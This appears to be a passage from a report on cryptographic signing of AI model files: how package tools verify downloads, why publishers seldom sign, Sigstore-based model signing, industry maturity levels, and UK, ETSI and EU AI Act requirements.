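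Only two tools, Go and vcpkg, verified every package they downloaded. Another nine did so if the project had a lockfile, which records the expected digest of each package. Five needed both a lockfile and extra steps, and the remaining nine gave no such protection. Signature checks were less common. Only Go checked signatures by default, six tools could do so after configuration, nine had missing or incomplete checks, and nine had no signatures to check.

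Both studies include Maven. Its registry has required publishers to sign for two decades, and nearly all of them do. But Maven's own tool doesn't check the signatures unless the user configures it to, so most Java programmers aren't protected automatically.

Ryan's proportions apply directly to the software around a model, including the library that checks model signatures, but not to tools that download models, because Ryan didn't test any. The Maven result suggests that a model hub could get every publisher to sign and still protect almost nobody if its download tool ignored the signatures.

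### Why so few publishers sign

The time needed to sign a model is the weakest explanation for why models often go unsigned. A publisher signs a release once, and Sigstore's developers needed only 32 minutes for the largest model they tried. Spoczynski and Melara argue that signing and checking very large models at every stage of development is impractical, because hashing time on ordinary processors grows in proportion to a model's size. That may be true for a company that changes a terabyte model every day.

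Unstable tools are a better reason to hesitate. IBM's warning about breaking changes would worry a company that has to maintain its systems for years. Even IBM's short instructions are inconsistent, with version 1.0.1 of the library in the text and version 1.1.1 in the install command below it.

In older signing systems, signatures often failed because keys were lost or had expired. Schorlemmer and colleagues couldn't find the public key for 23.4% of PyPI's signatures in 2023, and the owner had revoked the key for another 18.5%. Problems with public keys caused over 99% of the failures on both PyPI and Maven. Sigstore avoids most of these problems by using login accounts.

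Publishers also see little demand for signing. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used and published models on Hugging Face. Ten complained about missing information, such as details of the training data, and only three mentioned security or privacy. Almost all treated a model's popularity as a useful guide. Twelve people are too few to represent Hugging Face's users, but their answers fit Nesbitt's experience that signing seems pointless until something goes wrong.

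Schorlemmer and colleagues compared signing in the six months before and after major events and found no clear effect, although Nesbitt's point would suggest that a big attack persuades people to sign. Neither the SolarWinds attack of 2020 nor the US government's response to it noticeably changed signing on any of the registries. A 2019 break-in at Docker Hub didn't change signing on Docker Hub itself.

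The registries' decisions mattered more. Signing on PyPI fell after March 2018, when the site removed features that encouraged it. Signing on Docker Hub rose after the site began showing more information about where images came from. These are correlations, and the study could not compare signing rates on Maven before and after it made signing compulsory, because that happened too early, in 2005. Still, they suggest that a rule or a default setting at Hugging Face would increase signing more than another warning about attacks would.

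Publishers who start signing also tend to continue. Outside Maven, a new version was about 40 times as likely as average to be signed if an earlier version had been. This is partly because careful people sign everything, but it also fits the idea that learning how to sign is the main obstacle.

### Is it too early to adopt signing?

Meiklejohn and colleagues, who developed model signing with Sigstore, anticipate the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools change too quickly to build on, and that any good solution would add too much overhead. They answer the last objection with their measurements of signing speed. To deal with unstable tools, they propose that hubs adopt signing first, so that nobody has to build it into the many frameworks for training and running models.

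The answer on cost is convincing for publishers, but the answer on stability is only partly convincing. Hubs can hide changes in the tools from publishers, but a deployer that wants an independent check still needs its own working software. The critic also doesn't mention that publishers who wait can sign old models later only if somebody still has a copy they trust.

PyPI's experience can fairly be read as a warning against collecting signatures that nobody checks. For years it let publishers upload PGP signatures, an old type that relies on personal keys. Few did, and users couldn't verify many of the signatures that existed, so PyPI removed the feature in May 2023.

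But PyPI still supports signing. Steindler's *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems* describes how these five package systems are moving from PGP to signed build records, which link a package to the exact source code and build instructions used to make it. The records helped investigators respond when attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image recognition, in December 2024. Model publishers can skip PGP, since OMS already supports signing with a login account.

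### Three levels of maturity

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that organisations adopt signing in stages. At level 1, the publisher signs the model's files. Level 2 adds a signed record of what the model was derived from. Level 3 adds signed claims about how the publisher made and tested the model, and deployers' systems use these claims to accept or reject it automatically.

The signatures that NVIDIA and IBM describe belong at level 1. Signatures at that level protect against an intruder at the hub but not against a dishonest insider. In 2024 a maintainer of xz, a widely used compression program, put the code that activated a backdoor in the release archive but not in the public source code. The maintainer was authorized to make releases, so a signature would have been valid. Nesbitt notes that a rule comparing the archive with the source would have caught the difference, and a deployer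 needs level 3 claims to apply such a rule.

A deployer usually receives models from publishers at different levels. The coalition recommends falling back to simpler checks when a publisher can't supply detailed claims. But an intruder could trigger these simpler checks by deleting a model's claims, so the deployer should record what each publisher normally supplies and reject a model that arrives with less.

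The levels are voluntary advice from an industry coalition. Its board approved the paper in September 2025, but the paper isn't a formal standard.

### Advice from security agencies

Government agencies have recommended digests and signatures for models since at least November 2023, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US agency CISA published guidelines for secure AI development with the support of agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines advise developers to compute and share digests or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends.

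In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended that deployers use signatures and digests to confirm where each part of an AI system came from, store the digests of each release where attackers can't alter them, and isolate the storage that holds the weights. Further guidance in May 2025 recommends using quantum-resistant algorithms to sign datasets and each later revision of them.

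None of this guidance is binding on private companies. It can still matter in a dispute, because a customer or a court may ask why a company ignored well-known official advice. The 2026 US framework for early access to new models is also formally voluntary, and it covers who receives a model, not whether the files are genuine.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for anything a company must do to claim that it follows the code, and "should" for recommendations. One "shall" provision requires developers who make parts of a model available to others to release cryptographic hashes so that recipients can check those parts. Another requires developers and operators to assess how they control access to their models, data and training systems.

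The first provision does not require a signature. Example Labs could meet it with a signed manifest or with unsigned digests posted beside the model on a hub.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223. Companies don't have to follow a European Standard unless a law or contract requires it. For example, a hospital could require it in a contract to buy an AI system, and the supplier would then have to provide the hashes.

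### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act is binding, but it sets goals and mostly leaves the methods to companies. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Their providers must protect them against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against tampering with training data and pre-trained components. The article doesn't require signatures, but a company that builds a diagnostic system on a downloaded model could cite its signature checks as evidence of compliance.

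The act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so companies should check which date applies to them.

Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Commission can enforce this from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

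A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act, while others must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The code's security measures mainly protect unreleased weights from theft. They include limiting and monitoring access, encrypting stored weights and, where appropriate, using trusted execution environments.

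These measures no longer apply to a model once its provider has published the weights. Published weights don't need protection from theft, but publication is also when other people start copying, converting and hosting the files. Neither the act nor the code specifically requires the publisher to sign them. A hospital can ask for signatures in its contract if it pays for a model. If it downloads a free one, it can choose a publisher that signs, or test the model and sign its own copy.
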